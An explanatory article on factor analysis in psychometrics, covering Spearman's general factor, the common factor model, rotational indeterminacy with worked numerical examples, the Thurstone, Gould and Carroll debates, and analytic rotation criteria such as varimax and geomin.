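# Factor indeterminacy and rotation in psychometric factor analysis

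## What factor analysis is and what it tries to recover

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many observed variables by a few unobserved ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study mental ability, and it remains a standard tool of psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement by tests and questionnaires. For example, people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. A factor analyst supposes that these scores rise together because they all depend on a factor that no single test measures directly, and tries to infer that factor from the scores.

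The correlations do not fully determine the factors. An analyst can replace the factors with mixtures of one another (a rotation) without changing the fit, and many different sets of scores for the people tested qualify as the same factor. Different causal arrangements can also produce the same correlations. Psychologists and statisticians have argued for about a century over how much this matters.

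### Spearman's inference to one general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from +1, when the two sets match perfectly, through 0, when they have no linear relation, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other. At the start of the twentieth century, most attempts to correlate laboratory tests of the senses with intelligence in ordinary life had found little. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, suspected that poor measurement had hidden the connection. He tested the 24 oldest children in a Berkshire village school on how finely they could tell apart two pitches, two shades and two weights. Three judges ranked the same children for intelligence, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, the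 smallest being .25 and the average .38.

Spearman argued that .38 understated the true connection. Random error in two measures pulls their correlation towards zero, and an investigator can correct for this by division if he knows how well repeated measures of the same thing agree. Spearman treated the three senses as imperfect measures of one "General Discrimination", and the three rankings as imperfect measures of one "General Intelligence". The senses correlated .25 with one another on average and the rankings .55, so the corrected correlation was .38/√(.55 × .25), or about 1. He concluded that the element common to the senses is the same as the element common to the rankings.

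Spearman also tested the correction on target shooting. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands. Their hits correlated only .52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, which was the right answer. But Spearman knew beforehand that both were aiming at the same thing, whereas he was still trying to establish whether hearing, sight and touch measure the same thing. The corrected correlation for the senses is also sensitive to chance differences in the data. If the senses had correlated .35 with one another, a difference well within chance for 24 children, it would have been .87. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, a short account of his career, calls the samples very small but credits him with working out the basic principles of factor analysis without matrix algebra.

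The table that later writers remember comes from a second school, which prepared boys for Harrow. It uses data from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | .83 | – | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| English | .78 | .67 | – | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | – | .45 | .51 |
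| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | – | .40 |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | – |

The columns are nearly proportional. Compared with English, Classics correlates 1.24 times as strongly with French, 1.09 times with maths, 1.22 times with pitch and 1.24 times with music. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as a sign that all these activities draw, in differing amounts, on a single fundamental function "(or group of functions)", while the rest of each activity is specific to it. He later called the common part g. The rule had exceptions from the outset. Two Latin papers had something in common that they did not share with two French papers, and Spearman restricted his law to activities that are reasonably dissimilar.

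### The common factor model

The modern form of the idea allows any number of factors. For one person's scores on a set of tests, the model is

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of the person's test scores, and f is the list of that person's factor scores, which are their values on the common factors. A common factor is an unobserved variable assumed to influence several tests. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each loading is the weight of one factor in one test. The last term, e, contains the part of each test score that the common factors do not explain. Analysts usually standardise the tests and factors so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1.

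Two assumptions give the equation its content: the parts in e are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. Once the factors are held constant, then, no correlation among the tests remains. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, a 1994 review, illustrates this with house fires. The number of fire engines sent to a fire correlates with the damage done, but only because bigger fires bring more engines and do more damage. Among fires of the same size, the correlation would vanish. A factor analyst is like someone who has records of the engines and the damage but not of the fire's size, and who asks whether some third variable could account for the correlation.

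The assumptions lead to an equation for the correlations:

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

Σ is the table of correlations among the tests, with 1s down its diagonal. Φ is the table of correlations among the factors, and Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged. Ψ is a table with the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A test's unique variance is the part of its variance that the common factors don't explain, and the rest is its communality. For a standardised test, the two add up to 1.

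The correlation between two standardised tests is the average over people of the product of their scores, which with a single factor is (λ₁f + e₁)(λ₂f + e₂). Every term containing an e averages to zero, and f² averages to 1, so the correlation is λ₁λ₂. In the same way, the variance of the first test is λ₁² + ψ₁, where λ₁² is the communality and ψ₁ the unique variance. With two factors, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂, plus φ(λᵢ₁λⱼ₂ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₁) if the factors correlate by φ.

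The first equation concerns individual people and contains f, which nobody has observed. The second doesn't contain f, so an analyst can test the model against data. Steiger writes that early factor analysts, Spearman above all, found it almost magical that they could check whether a small set of explanatory variables could exist without ever seeing one. The check involves these variables only through their loadings and their correlations.

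### Four tests and one factor

A small example, Example A, will serve throughout. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, imagines a great many people taking four tests, with these correlations:

r₁₂ = .48, r₁₃ = .40, r₁₄ = .32, r₂₃ = .30, r₂₄ = .24, r₃₄ = .20

If one factor lies behind them, each correlation is a product of two loadings. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₁₃ gives λ₁²λ₂λ₃, and dividing by r₂₃ removes λ₂λ₃:

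λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ = (.48 × .40)/.30 = .64

So the first loading is .8. The others follow by division: .48/.8 = .6, .40/.8 = .5 and .32/.8 = .4.

| Test | Loading | Communality | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | .64 | .36 |
| 2 | .6 | .36 | .64 |
| 3 | .5 | .25 | .75 |
| 4 | .4 | .16 | .84 |

Reversing the sign of all four loadings would fit equally well, since it only reverses the direction of the factor's scale. The factor explains 1.41 of the 4 units of variance, or about 35 per cent, yet it accounts for the correlations completely.

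The calculation of λ₁ used only three tests, and three tests cannot put the model at risk, because three correlations will nearly always yield three loadings. (The exceptions are cases where a loading comes out impossible, for instance above 1.) A fourth test adds three correlations and only one new loading, so the numbers can now disagree. The three ways of pairing off four tests must give equal products, because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄:

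r₁₂r₃₄ = .48 × .20 = .096
r₁₃r₂₄ = .40 × .24 = .096
r₁₄r₂₃ = .32 × .30 = .096

The difference between any two of these products is a tetrad difference, and here all the tetrad differences are zero. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, made this his criterion for g. By his own account, his 1904 argument had rested on the correction for error, and he later reached the more convenient tetrad equation through several intermediate steps. He also reported a proof of the converse, that whenever all the tetrad differences in a table are zero, every score can be divided into a general part and a specific part, with the specific parts uncorrelated with g and with one another. The theorem guarantees that such a division is possible but doesn't show that the scores came about that way.

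In real tables, the tetrad differences are never all exactly zero. In his textbook *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951), a long-standing critic of Spearman, calculates all 45 tetrad differences for six tests from a 1910 study. Ignoring sign, 28 were below .1, 13 were between .1 and .2, and 4 were larger, up to .28. Chance variation in a limited sample scatters tetrad differences around zero even when one factor is correct, so Spearman needed a formula for how much scatter to expect. He obtained one only shortly before the 1927 book, and described the lack of it as a long-standing and grave defect.

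### Factors and components

Many researchers summarise a set of tests with principal component analysis, which software often offers alongside factor analysis. A component is an exact weighted sum of the observed scores, so anyone with the scores can compute it. In the factor model, each observed score is instead a weighted sum of the factors plus a part that the factors don't explain.

Revelle (2025), in *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, compares the methods on a table of correlations among six tests, which Thomson had used to explain g. The factor loadings are .9, .8, .7, .6, .5 and .4, and their products reproduce every correlation exactly. The loadings on the first component are .88, .83, .77, .69, .60 and .50, and their products are too high. For example, the component implies a correlation of .30 between the two weakest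 tests, which actually correlate .20. This happens because a component has to account for as much as it can of each test's whole variance, shown on the diagonal of the table, including the part that the test shares with no other, whereas a factor has to account only for what the tests have in common.

Example A happens to be Revelle's table with the first and third tests removed. The four remaining tests keep their factor loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4. Their loadings on the first component change from .83, .69, .60 and .50 to about .81, .74, .67 and .58, because the component is now a sum of a different set of tests. Factor loadings stay the same as long as the model fits both the larger and the smaller set. This stability makes the factor model attractive to anyone who hopes to find something that exists apart from a particular set of tests.

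As a result, no weighted sum of the tests can be the factor. Johnson proves this algebraically, and counting dimensions gives the same result. Suppose f in Example A were a weighted sum of the four scores. Each unique part is a test score minus a multiple of f, so it would also be a weighted sum of the four scores. Then f and the four unique parts would be five non-constant, mutually uncorrelated variables, but weighted sums of four scores can produce at most four such variables. In Steiger's terms, common factors must go beyond the space of the tests, whereas components stay inside it.

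### Four questions

"What are the factors?" runs together several questions that need different kinds of evidence.

- Which model produced the correlations? This covers the number of factors, the division of each test's variance into common and unique parts, and whether common factors are the right kind of cause at all. With only two tests, a correlation of .48 could come from loadings of .8 and .6 or equally from .96 and .5.
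- Which axes should describe the factors? Once there are two or more, the analyst must choose among rotations that fit equally well.
- Which score does each person have? The loadings can be fully known while the values of f remain open.
- What does the factor refer to? Spearman compared his definition of g to betting on a card by its back: the bet picks out one definite card, though nobody has seen its face. He defined g as whatever is common to the abilities that satisfy the tetrad equation, guessed that it might be a kind of mental energy, and doubted that the name "intelligence" helped.

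A larger sample would not settle any of these questions. Testing more people brings the estimated correlations closer to their true values, which helps show whether a tetrad difference is really zero. But the correlations in Example A are exact by construction, as if the whole population had sat the tests, and they still do not determine what kind of cause produced them, what any one person's factor score is, or what the factor refers to. If there were a second factor, the choice of axes would also be open. Steiger makes the point explicitly about factor scores, writing that their indeterminacy "exists at the population level".

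## Why the same correlations allow many sets of factors

When a model has two or more common factors, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations. An analyst can rotate the axes that define the factors, which changes the loadings and the names the analyst would give the factors, but not the correlations that the model implies. Psychometricians call this rotational indeterminacy. It contributed to a long dispute between those who found one general factor in mental tests and those who found several separate abilities, since both sides could be describing the same correlations.

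### What a rotation changes

Suppose first that the factors are uncorrelated with one another, or orthogonal. Their table of correlations, Φ, then has 1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it drops out of the equation for the correlations among the tests:

Σ = ΛΛ′ + Ψ

Now take any orthogonal matrix T. This is a square table of numbers that turns a set of axes (and may reverse some of them) while keeping them at right angles. Its defining property is that TT′ = I, where I is the table with 1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by I changes nothing. If the analyst replaces Λ with ΛT, then

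(ΛT)(ΛT)′ = ΛTT′Λ′ = ΛΛ′

The new loadings imply the same Σ, with the same Ψ. With one factor, T can only be +1 or −1, so only the sign of the loadings was undetermined in Example A. With two factors, T can rotate the axes through any angle.

Rotating the loadings also rotates the factor scores, to f* = T′f, and (ΛT)f* = ΛTT′f = Λf. The common factors therefore account for exactly the same part of each person's test scores as before, so examining the individual scores instead of the correlations would not help an analyst choose between the two sets of factors.

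Allowing the factors to correlate (oblique factors) gives the analyst more freedom. Any square matrix M with an inverse will do, provided that it keeps each factor's variance at 1. The loadings become ΛM, the factors become M⁻¹f, and their correlations become M⁻¹Φ(M⁻¹)′. Multiplying out, each M cancels against an M⁻¹:

(ΛM)(M⁻¹Φ(M⁻¹)′)(ΛM)′ = ΛΦΛ′

An analyst rotating two factors can choose one angle if the factors must stay orthogonal, or two, one for each axis, if they can be oblique. With ten factors, the analyst can choose 45 angles in the orthogonal case and 90 in the oblique case.

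Rotation does not change Ψ, so each test keeps its communality and the model's fit stays the same. The factors also span the same space, so any weighted sum of the old factors is also a weighted sum of the new ones. But the loadings, the correlations between factors and the share of the variance credited to each factor all depend on where the analyst puts the axes.

Steiger separates this problem from the question of whether the correlations determine Ψ. With p tests and m factors, they almost certainly do if (p − m)² is larger than p + m, but even then they do not determine the loadings.

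### Four descriptions of the same six tests

Example B has three verbal tests, three spatial tests and two uncorrelated factors. Each verbal test loads .7 on the first factor and .4 on the second, and each spatial test loads .7 and −.4. Two tests of the same kind therefore correlate .49 + .16 = .65, while a verbal and a spatial test correlate .49 − .16 = .33. Every test has a communality of .65. Six tests and two factors meet the condition for fixing Ψ, since 16 is larger than 8.

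In this general-and-contrast solution, a psychologist would probably read the first factor as general ability. The second contrasts people who are better with words and people who are better with shapes.

Turning the axes by 45° gives two new factors, (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. A verbal test loads (.7 + .4)/√2 = .78 on the first and (.7 − .4)/√2 = .21 on the second, and a spatial test loads .21 and .78. The same psychologist would now see a verbal factor and a spatial factor, but no general factor. The correlation of .33 between the two kinds of test comes from the small loadings, since 2 × .78 × .21 = .33.

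If we plot each test as a point whose coordinates are its loadings, the verbal tests all fall at one point and the spatial tests at another. Both points are √.65 = .81 from the origin, and the lines to them from the origin form an angle of about 59°. Because this is not a right angle, only oblique axes, which represent correlated factors, can pass through both points. With these axes, each test loads .81 on the factor for its own kind and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate .33/.65 = .51, the cosine of the angle. A verbal test still correlates .81 × .51 = .41 with the spatial factor, despite its zero loading, because the factors are correlated.

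The analyst can then treat the two factors as if they were tests and suppose that a higher-order general factor produces their correlation of .51. If both factors load equally on it, each loading must be √.51 = .71. A test then loads .81 × .71 = .57 on the general factor. The general factor leaves 1 − .51 = .49 of the verbal factor's variance unexplained, so a verbal test loads .81 × √.49 = .57 on that remaining part. The two loadings are nearly equal only because of the numbers chosen. John Schmid and John Leiman published this method of converting correlated factors into a general factor and uncorrelated group factors in 1957, and psychometricians call it the Schmid–Leiman transformation.

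| Solution | Loadings of a verbal test | Loadings of a spatial test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-and-contrast | .70, .40 | .70, −.40 | 0 |
| Turned by 45° | .78, .21 | .21, .78 | 0 |
| Correlated | .81, 0 | 0, .81 | .51 |
| Hierarchical (general, verbal, spatial) | .57, .57, 0 | .57, 0, .57 | 0 |

Before rounding, all four solutions reproduce the correlations of .65 and .33 exactly. The hierarchical solution has three factors instead of two, so it is not strictly a rotation of the others. Its general factor lies partly outside the space spanned by the verbal and spatial factors.

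The hierarchical general factor also differs from the first factor of the general-and-contrast solution. It accounts for 51 per cent of the common variance, while the first factor accounts for 75 per cent. If the hierarchical solution is correct, the two correlate .82. The correlation would be higher in a more varied battery, reaching about .95 with ten kinds of test instead of two, if the kinds were related to one another in the same way.

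The equal second-order loadings are an assumption, because the two factors have only one correlation and any pair of loadings whose product is .51 would explain it. If the verbal factor loaded .90 and the spatial factor .56, the verbal tests would load .73 on the general factor and the spatial tests .45.

### Thurstone's abilities and the return of g

Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, built a research programme on solutions with several separate abilities. *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941), written with his wife Thelma Gwinn Thurstone, describes the study behind his 1938 monograph *Primary Mental Abilities* as one of 56 tests given to college student volunteers. Thurstone placed his axes by simple structure, his rule of preferring the rotation that leaves each test with many near-zero loadings. He obtained abilities such as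 number, space, memory, verbal comprehension and word fluency, but no general factor.

Holzinger and Harman, two of Thurstone's colleagues at Chicago, had already analysed the same data by the bi-factor method, in which every test may load on a general factor and subsets of tests also load on group factors. The hierarchical solution in Example B has this form. Thurstone had given them his correlations before he published, and *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses* (Holzinger and Harman, 1938) reports 57 tests and 240 students. To find the groups, they started from a pair of highly correlated tests and added one test at a time. At each step they divided the average correlation within the group by the average correlation of its members with all the other tests, and they generally rejected a test that made this ratio drop sharply. They then estimated the general factor, examined the correlations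 it left unexplained, and regrouped some of the tests.

A large general factor appeared, with first-pass loadings from .25 to .87. Holzinger and Harman report that the final loadings were close to these. The average squared loading is .30, so the general factor accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance of a typical test. The correlations were tetrachoric, meaning they were estimated from scores split into high and low, and such estimates carry a good deal of chance error. With the group factors included, the model fitted about as well as these data allowed, since the 1,596 residual correlations were no more scattered than chance alone would make them.

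The group factors agreed closely with Thurstone's abilities. The arithmetical factor covered exactly the tests that Thurstone had assigned to number, and the spatial and memory factors nearly matched his. His induction factor had no counterpart among the group factors. The general factor may have absorbed it, since the three analogies tests, which require reasoning, had general loadings between .77 and .87.

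Holzinger and Harman said they found a general factor where Thurstone did not because they had assumed one existed and because almost all the correlations were positive, which gave them a basis for estimating it. They also noted that each of Thurstone's factors is a weighted sum of their general factor and the matching group factor. Likewise, in Example B, the verbal factor of the correlated solution is .71 times the general factor plus .70 times the verbal group factor. Spearman and Hans Eysenck each reanalyzed Thurstone's data in 1939 and also found a general factor.

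Thurstone's next large study produced a general factor by his own method. Thurstone and Thurstone gave 60 tests to 1,154 eighth-grade children in fifteen Chicago schools, in eleven one-hour sessions, and analysed the 710 children with complete records. They extracted ten factors and moved the axes eighteen times towards an oblique simple structure. Some of the factors separated tests that look alike. A vocabulary test in which children ticked the word with the right meaning loaded .68 on verbal comprehension and .02 on word fluency. A test in which they supplied synonyms for easy words loaded .51 on word fluency and almost exactly zero on verbal comprehension.

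Six of the ten factors had a reasonably clear meaning, and all fifteen correlations among these six were positive, though those with memory were small. Thurstone and Thurstone fitted a single second-order factor to them, using one of Spearman's formulas. The right-hand column of the table gives the squared loading, which is the share of each ability's variance that the second-order factor explains.

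| Ability | Loading on the second-order factor | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | .715 | .51 |
| Induction | .630 | .40 |
| Word fluency | .615 | .38 |
| Space | .502 | .25 |
| Number | .399 | .16 |
| Rote memory | .143 | .02 |

This is stronger evidence than the second-order factor in Example B. A single correlation between two factors is always consistent with a general factor, but here six loadings had to account for fifteen correlations and could easily have failed to. The largest error was .11, for the correlation between space and induction. Thurstone and Thurstone wrote that the result seemed to support Spearman's claim. They also reported that the abilities correlated less in adults than in these children, except for the two verbal abilities.

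According to Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, Thurstone supposed almost from the start that his factors might be correlated. He described them as uncorrelated in 1938 mainly because he did not yet have satisfactory methods for handling correlated factors, not because he had set out to abolish g. Thurstone later recalled the psychologist Edward Thorndike suggesting that too many innovations in one paper would reduce its impact.

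### Gould's argument and Carroll's reply

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the dispute to a wide public in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. The book attacked the practice of treating intelligence as a single thing in the head, which he called reification. He argued that Spearman's g is an axis through the middle of a bundle of test vectors, and that it disappeared when Thurstone rotated the axes, although no information was lost. Gould asked how g could be an entity if it represents only one of many possible ways of placing the axes. He repeated the argument in a 1994 review of *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and social class by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, where he wrote that g disappears "(or greatly attenuates)" in equivalent solutions.

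Example B confirms the mathematics. Turning the axes by 45° removes the factor on which every test loads .7 but leaves the fit unchanged. A small change to the example strengthens Gould's point. If every verbal test loads .57 on both factors, and every spatial test loads .57 on the first and −.57 on the second, then all six tests load equally on the first factor, which looks as general as before. But the correlation between a verbal and a spatial test is .57² − .57² = 0. A column of positive loadings can therefore appear even when the two kinds of test are uncorrelated, so by itself it is not evidence of a general ability.

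But Gould's argument applies as much to Thurstone's abilities as to g. Turning the axes back by 45° removes the verbal and spatial factors just as thoroughly, so if rotation shows that g is unreal, it shows the same of those factors. A factor could still be real, because two descriptions can fit equally well while only one of them matches the causes. The argument does show that a factor's appearance in one well-fitting solution isn't enough to establish that it exists.

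The psychologist John B. Carroll, who spent much of his career on factor-analytic studies of ability, replied that Gould had left out the work that followed Thurstone's rotation of the axes. When the data support correlated factors, an analyst can look for a higher-order factor behind them and use the Schmid–Leiman transformation to find how much each test depends on it. Gould knew that Thurstone had accepted a second-order g, but dismissed it as "merely a fancier way" of acknowledging that mental tests correlate positively. He argued that the geometry guarantees such a factor and that it rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a table of tests.

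Carroll was right that nothing guarantees a higher-order factor. In the altered version of Example B, the axes through the two clusters are at right angles, so the factors are uncorrelated and there is no higher-order factor. Gould's description is fair for the original version, where the squared general loading is just the correlation between a verbal and a spatial test, .33. With more factors, however, a single second-order factor has to reproduce a whole pattern of correlations. It did so for the Chicago children, but positive correlations alone don't ensure that it can.

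The figures favour Carroll's view of the size of g. He estimated that a higher-order factor such as g typically makes up about half of the common variance in a cognitive test, though the proportion varies a good deal. In Example B, g makes up .33/.65, or 51 per cent. When each test loads on only one ability, g's share of the test's common variance equals the share of that ability which g explains. By this reckoning, g's share in the Chicago results would be about half for verbal tests and 2 per cent for memory tests. The average over the six abilities would be 29 per cent, which is well below Carroll's typical figure but not a small percentage.

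Carroll accepted that in a sense rotation loses no information, and compared it to the endless pairs of numbers whose product is 48. But he argued that placing the axes correctly adds information, because it specifies more clearly how much each test measures each factor. His argument assumes that loadings are generally zero or positive. In Example B, this assumption rules out the general-and-contrast solution, which has loadings of −.4, but not the solution turned by 45°, where every loading is positive, the factors are uncorrelated and no higher-order factor follows. Choosing the correlated solution requires a further preference for zero loadings.

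He also pointed out that standard procedures can recover a known simple structure, including a general factor, from the correlations it generates. The procedures would return the same structure if the general-and-contrast solution had generated the correlations, because the correlations would be identical.

The general factor that Carroll defended therefore depends on where the analyst first puts the axes. Suppose an analyst starts from the solution turned by 45° and moves the two axes toward each other by equal amounts. The correlation between the factors rises from zero to .51 when the axes reach the clusters, and all the loadings stay positive until then. If the analyst stopped when the factors correlated .25 and then applied the Schmid–Leiman transformation, each test would have a general loading of .44 instead of .57, and the general factor would make up 30 per cent of the common variance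 instead of 51. Stopping at zero would give no general factor. The correlations among the six tests are the same throughout, so anyone who argues for a general loading of .57 needs a reason for passing the axes through the clusters.

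## Rules for choosing one rotation, and when the data can choose

The correlations don't determine the position of the factor axes, so an analyst who wants a single set of factors has to add a rule for placing the axes. Thurstone's simple structure is the best-known rule. Later psychometricians turned it into formulas that a computer can optimise, and the choice of formula can determine whether a general factor appears. People's scores also contain information that is not in their correlations. If the factors are independent and not normally distributed, this information can be enough to fix the axes.

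### Thurstone's simple structure

In *The Vectors of Mind*, an address to the American Psychological Association, Thurstone (1934) accepted that the location of the axes is arbitrary. He used clusters of tests instead, because rotation does not change where the clusters lie relative to one another. In nine tests that W. P. Alexander had given in Glasgow, for example, the five verbal tests formed one cluster and the four performance tests another. The lines to the two clusters did not form a right angle, so Thurstone proposed oblique axes, at least for the time being.

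By 1947 he had a more general rule. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists its five parts. With m factors, simple structure requires that:

1. Each test has at least one zero loading.
2. Each factor has at least m tests with zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests have a zero loading on one but not on the other.
4. With four or more factors, every pair has several tests with zero loadings on both.
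5. For every pair of factors, few tests load on both.

The correlated solution of Example B satisfies these rules. A general factor breaks the second rule because no test has a zero loading on it, so under simple structure it can appear only as a higher-order factor that explains the correlations among the other factors.

Thurstone wanted to describe each test with as few factors as possible, but he also had a scientific reason for the rule. Thurstone and Thurstone argued that a test's loadings should not change when the test moves to another battery taken by the same people, provided that both batteries represent its factors well. The general-and-contrast solution in Example B fails this requirement. Its first axis runs through the average position of all the tests, so adding three more verbal tests like the first three shifts the axis towards the verbal cluster. The verbal tests' loadings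 on this axis rise from .70 to .76, and those of the spatial tests fall to .61. Axes drawn through the two clusters do not move when the tests are added.

Thurstone and Thurstone compared their 60-test study with a second battery of 21 tests, three for each of seven factors, given to 437 other Chicago children. The loadings in the two batteries agreed closely, but this agreement was fairly easy to get because they had picked the 21 tests partly for their high loadings in the first study. The correlations between the factors were much less stable. Induction and number correlated .24 in the first battery and .54 in the second. The second-order general factor changed as a result, and its average share of the six abilities rose from 29 to 39 per cent.

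### Varimax and the general factor

Before computers, rotation by hand could take weeks or months, and the analyst's knowledge of the tests guided each step. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, replaced this judgement with a formula. Varimax is the orthogonal rotation that makes the following quantity as large as possible, where p is the number of tests:

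V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is large when some tests load highly on the factor and the rest hardly at all, and it is zero when all the tests load equally.

In the general-and-contrast solution of Example B, every squared loading is .49 on the first factor and .16 on the second. Neither column varies, so V = 0. After a 45° rotation, each factor has three squared loadings of .605 and three of .045. The variance is .28² = .078 for each factor, so V = .157. For a rotation by any angle θ, V = .157 sin² 2θ, so the solution with a general factor is the worst possible by this criterion and the solution with two group factors is the best.

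Varimax would remove the general factor even if the evidence for separate abilities were slight. If the loadings of ±.4 in Example B shrank to ±.2, tests of the same kind would correlate .53 and tests of different kinds .45, but varimax would still turn the axes by 45°. Quartimax, an earlier criterion that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings, would not turn them, because the sum is 1.45 with the general factor and 1.08 without it. With the original loadings, quartimax agrees with varimax. Kiers (2016) recounts in a talk on the paper that Kaiser objected to quartimax because it simplifies the description of each test but not of each factor, and so often gives a general factor.

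Kaiser also had a deeper defence of varimax, based on invariance across batteries, which he regarded as the ultimate test of a rotation, not simple structure. He divided each test's loadings by the square root of its communality, so that all tests counted equally. He proved that the axes then do not change when tests are added or removed, as long as there are two factors and every test belongs to one of two pure clusters. Kiers points out that the result does not extend to more factors, and that it holds for any criterion based on the variances of the columns. A commentary published by Psychometrika adds that it holds even when the variances are minimised. In Example B, minimising them gives back the general-and-contrast solution, so Kaiser's theorem supports keeping the general factor as much as removing it. The psychologist Ertel, in *Factor Analysis*, rejects simple structure altogether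 and proposes Varimin, a rotation that minimises the variances in this way.

### Oblique and bifactor rotation

In Example B, varimax leaves each test with a small loading of .21. Promax removes most of it in two steps. It first raises the varimax loadings to a power, keeping their signs, which shrinks small loadings much more than large ones. It then finds oblique axes whose loadings are as close as possible to these powered values. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to the test scores of language models, gives the usual power as 3 or 4. With a power of 4, .78 and .21 become .37 and .002. The resulting oblique solution is nearly the same as the correlated solution, with loadings of about .80 and .004 and a correlation of .50 between the factors.

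The oblimin criteria work directly on the oblique loadings. The simplest of them, direct quartimin, multiplies each test's squared loadings on every pair of factors and minimizes the sum of these products. In Example B the sum is .47 for the general-and-contrast solution, .16 after a turn of 45° and 0 for the correlated solution, so direct quartimin moves the axes all the way to the clusters.

Bifactor rotation favours a general factor instead. Robert Jennrich and Peter Bentler, who introduced it in 2011, applied a simplicity criterion to every factor except the first, which leaves the first free to influence all the tests. The criterion doesn't determine how large this general factor is. If we add an empty third factor to Example B, their version of quartimin gives a perfect score of zero to the hierarchical solution, but also to the general-and-contrast solution and to the hierarchical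 solution in which verbal tests load .73 and spatial tests .45 on the general factor.

Analysts usually apply several rotations, try to interpret each result and compare them, according to *FactorFlow* (2026), which presents software that uses a language model to help interpret factors.

### Tests on data with known causes

Analysts can judge a rule by applying it to data whose causes they already know. Thurstone imagined thirty boxes and calculated 26 measures from the height, length and width of each. Three were the dimensions themselves, and the others were combinations such as h²l, h/w and hlw. He extracted three factors, rotated them by hand and recovered good approximations of height, length and width, although most of the measures were not linear functions of the dimensions.

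The problem was harder to solve by computer. A program that improves a rotation step by step can stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it, so Browne ran each of several criteria on these data from 100 random starting positions. Two of the criteria, infomax and minimum entropy, use measures of concentration from information theory. Geomin multiplies together a test's squared loadings on all the factors, so one near-zero loading is enough to keep the product small.

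| Criterion | Different solutions found | Starts that reached a satisfactory solution | Was that solution the best-scoring one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | 1 | 0% | – |
| Direct quartimin | 1 | 0% | – |
| Minimum entropy, orthogonal | 2 | 56% | No |
| Geomin, orthogonal | 4 | 27% | No |
| Infomax, oblique | 6 | 12% | No |
| Geomin, oblique | 4 | 16% | Yes |

Varimax and direct quartimin reached the same wrong answer every time, so a stable result was not evidence of a correct one. They failed because they favor solutions in which each measure loads on a single factor, and 23 of the 26 measures depend on two or three dimensions. The other criteria could reach the right answer, but in most cases a wrong answer scored better, and an analyst who did not already know the right one would have chosen the wrong one.

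Edward Cureton and Stanley Mulaik's weighting scheme gives less weight to tests that seem to depend on several factors. With this weighting, every criterion Browne tried on the boxes produced a satisfactory solution. He then built an example where the scheme fails, in which ten tests each load on one of three uncorrelated factors and two weak tests load .1 on two factors. The scheme gives the ten clear tests no weight, and the first four end up with loadings of .52 on all three factors. Varimax without the weighting recovers the true loadings almost exactly.

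Raymond Cattell called data sets with known causes plasmodes, and built them from physical objects. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* lists his studies of balls and of cups of coffee alongside Thurstone's boxes, and notes that each is a single demonstration. In *The Uniqueness and Significance of Simple Structure*, Cattell and Gorsuch compared the ball data with two sets of relatively random data, rotating each set to get as many near-zero loadings as possible. The ball data had more near-zero loadings than the random data, and rotations from different starting positions came closer to the same solution. An analyst can therefore get some evidence of simple structure from the data, but this doesn't show that the causes of mental test scores are arranged in the same way.

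With real tests, two rotation criteria can agree on one battery and disagree on a larger one. Browne rotated eight factors from 16 tests of the Woodcock–Johnson battery, taken by 763 people. Geomin and an oblique relative of varimax gave nearly the same factors. When he analysed the 16 tests together with 17 others, using data from at most 294 people, the two criteria diverged. A test of memory for names had loaded .98 and .96 on one factor under the two criteria in the smaller battery, but it loaded only .24 and .07 on the factor with the same label in the larger one. The smaller sample may explain part of the change. Browne concluded that no program could yet replace human judgement when most tests depend on several factors.

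Mathematical guarantees for rotation mostly cover simple cases. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) reports that existing results apply when each test depends on at most one factor. In its simulations with three factors, rotation also worked when only a quarter of the tests were this simple. Whether rotation can reliably recover more general patterns of zero loadings remains open.

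### Fixing loadings in advance

An analyst with a theory about the tests can specify which loadings should be zero instead of searching for them. Jöreskog's *On Rotation to a Specified Simple Structure* (1965) gives a procedure that rotates the factors to make the loadings in chosen positions small. His 1969 confirmatory factor analysis instead fixes chosen loadings, usually at exactly zero, estimates the rest, and tests whether the whole model fits the correlations.

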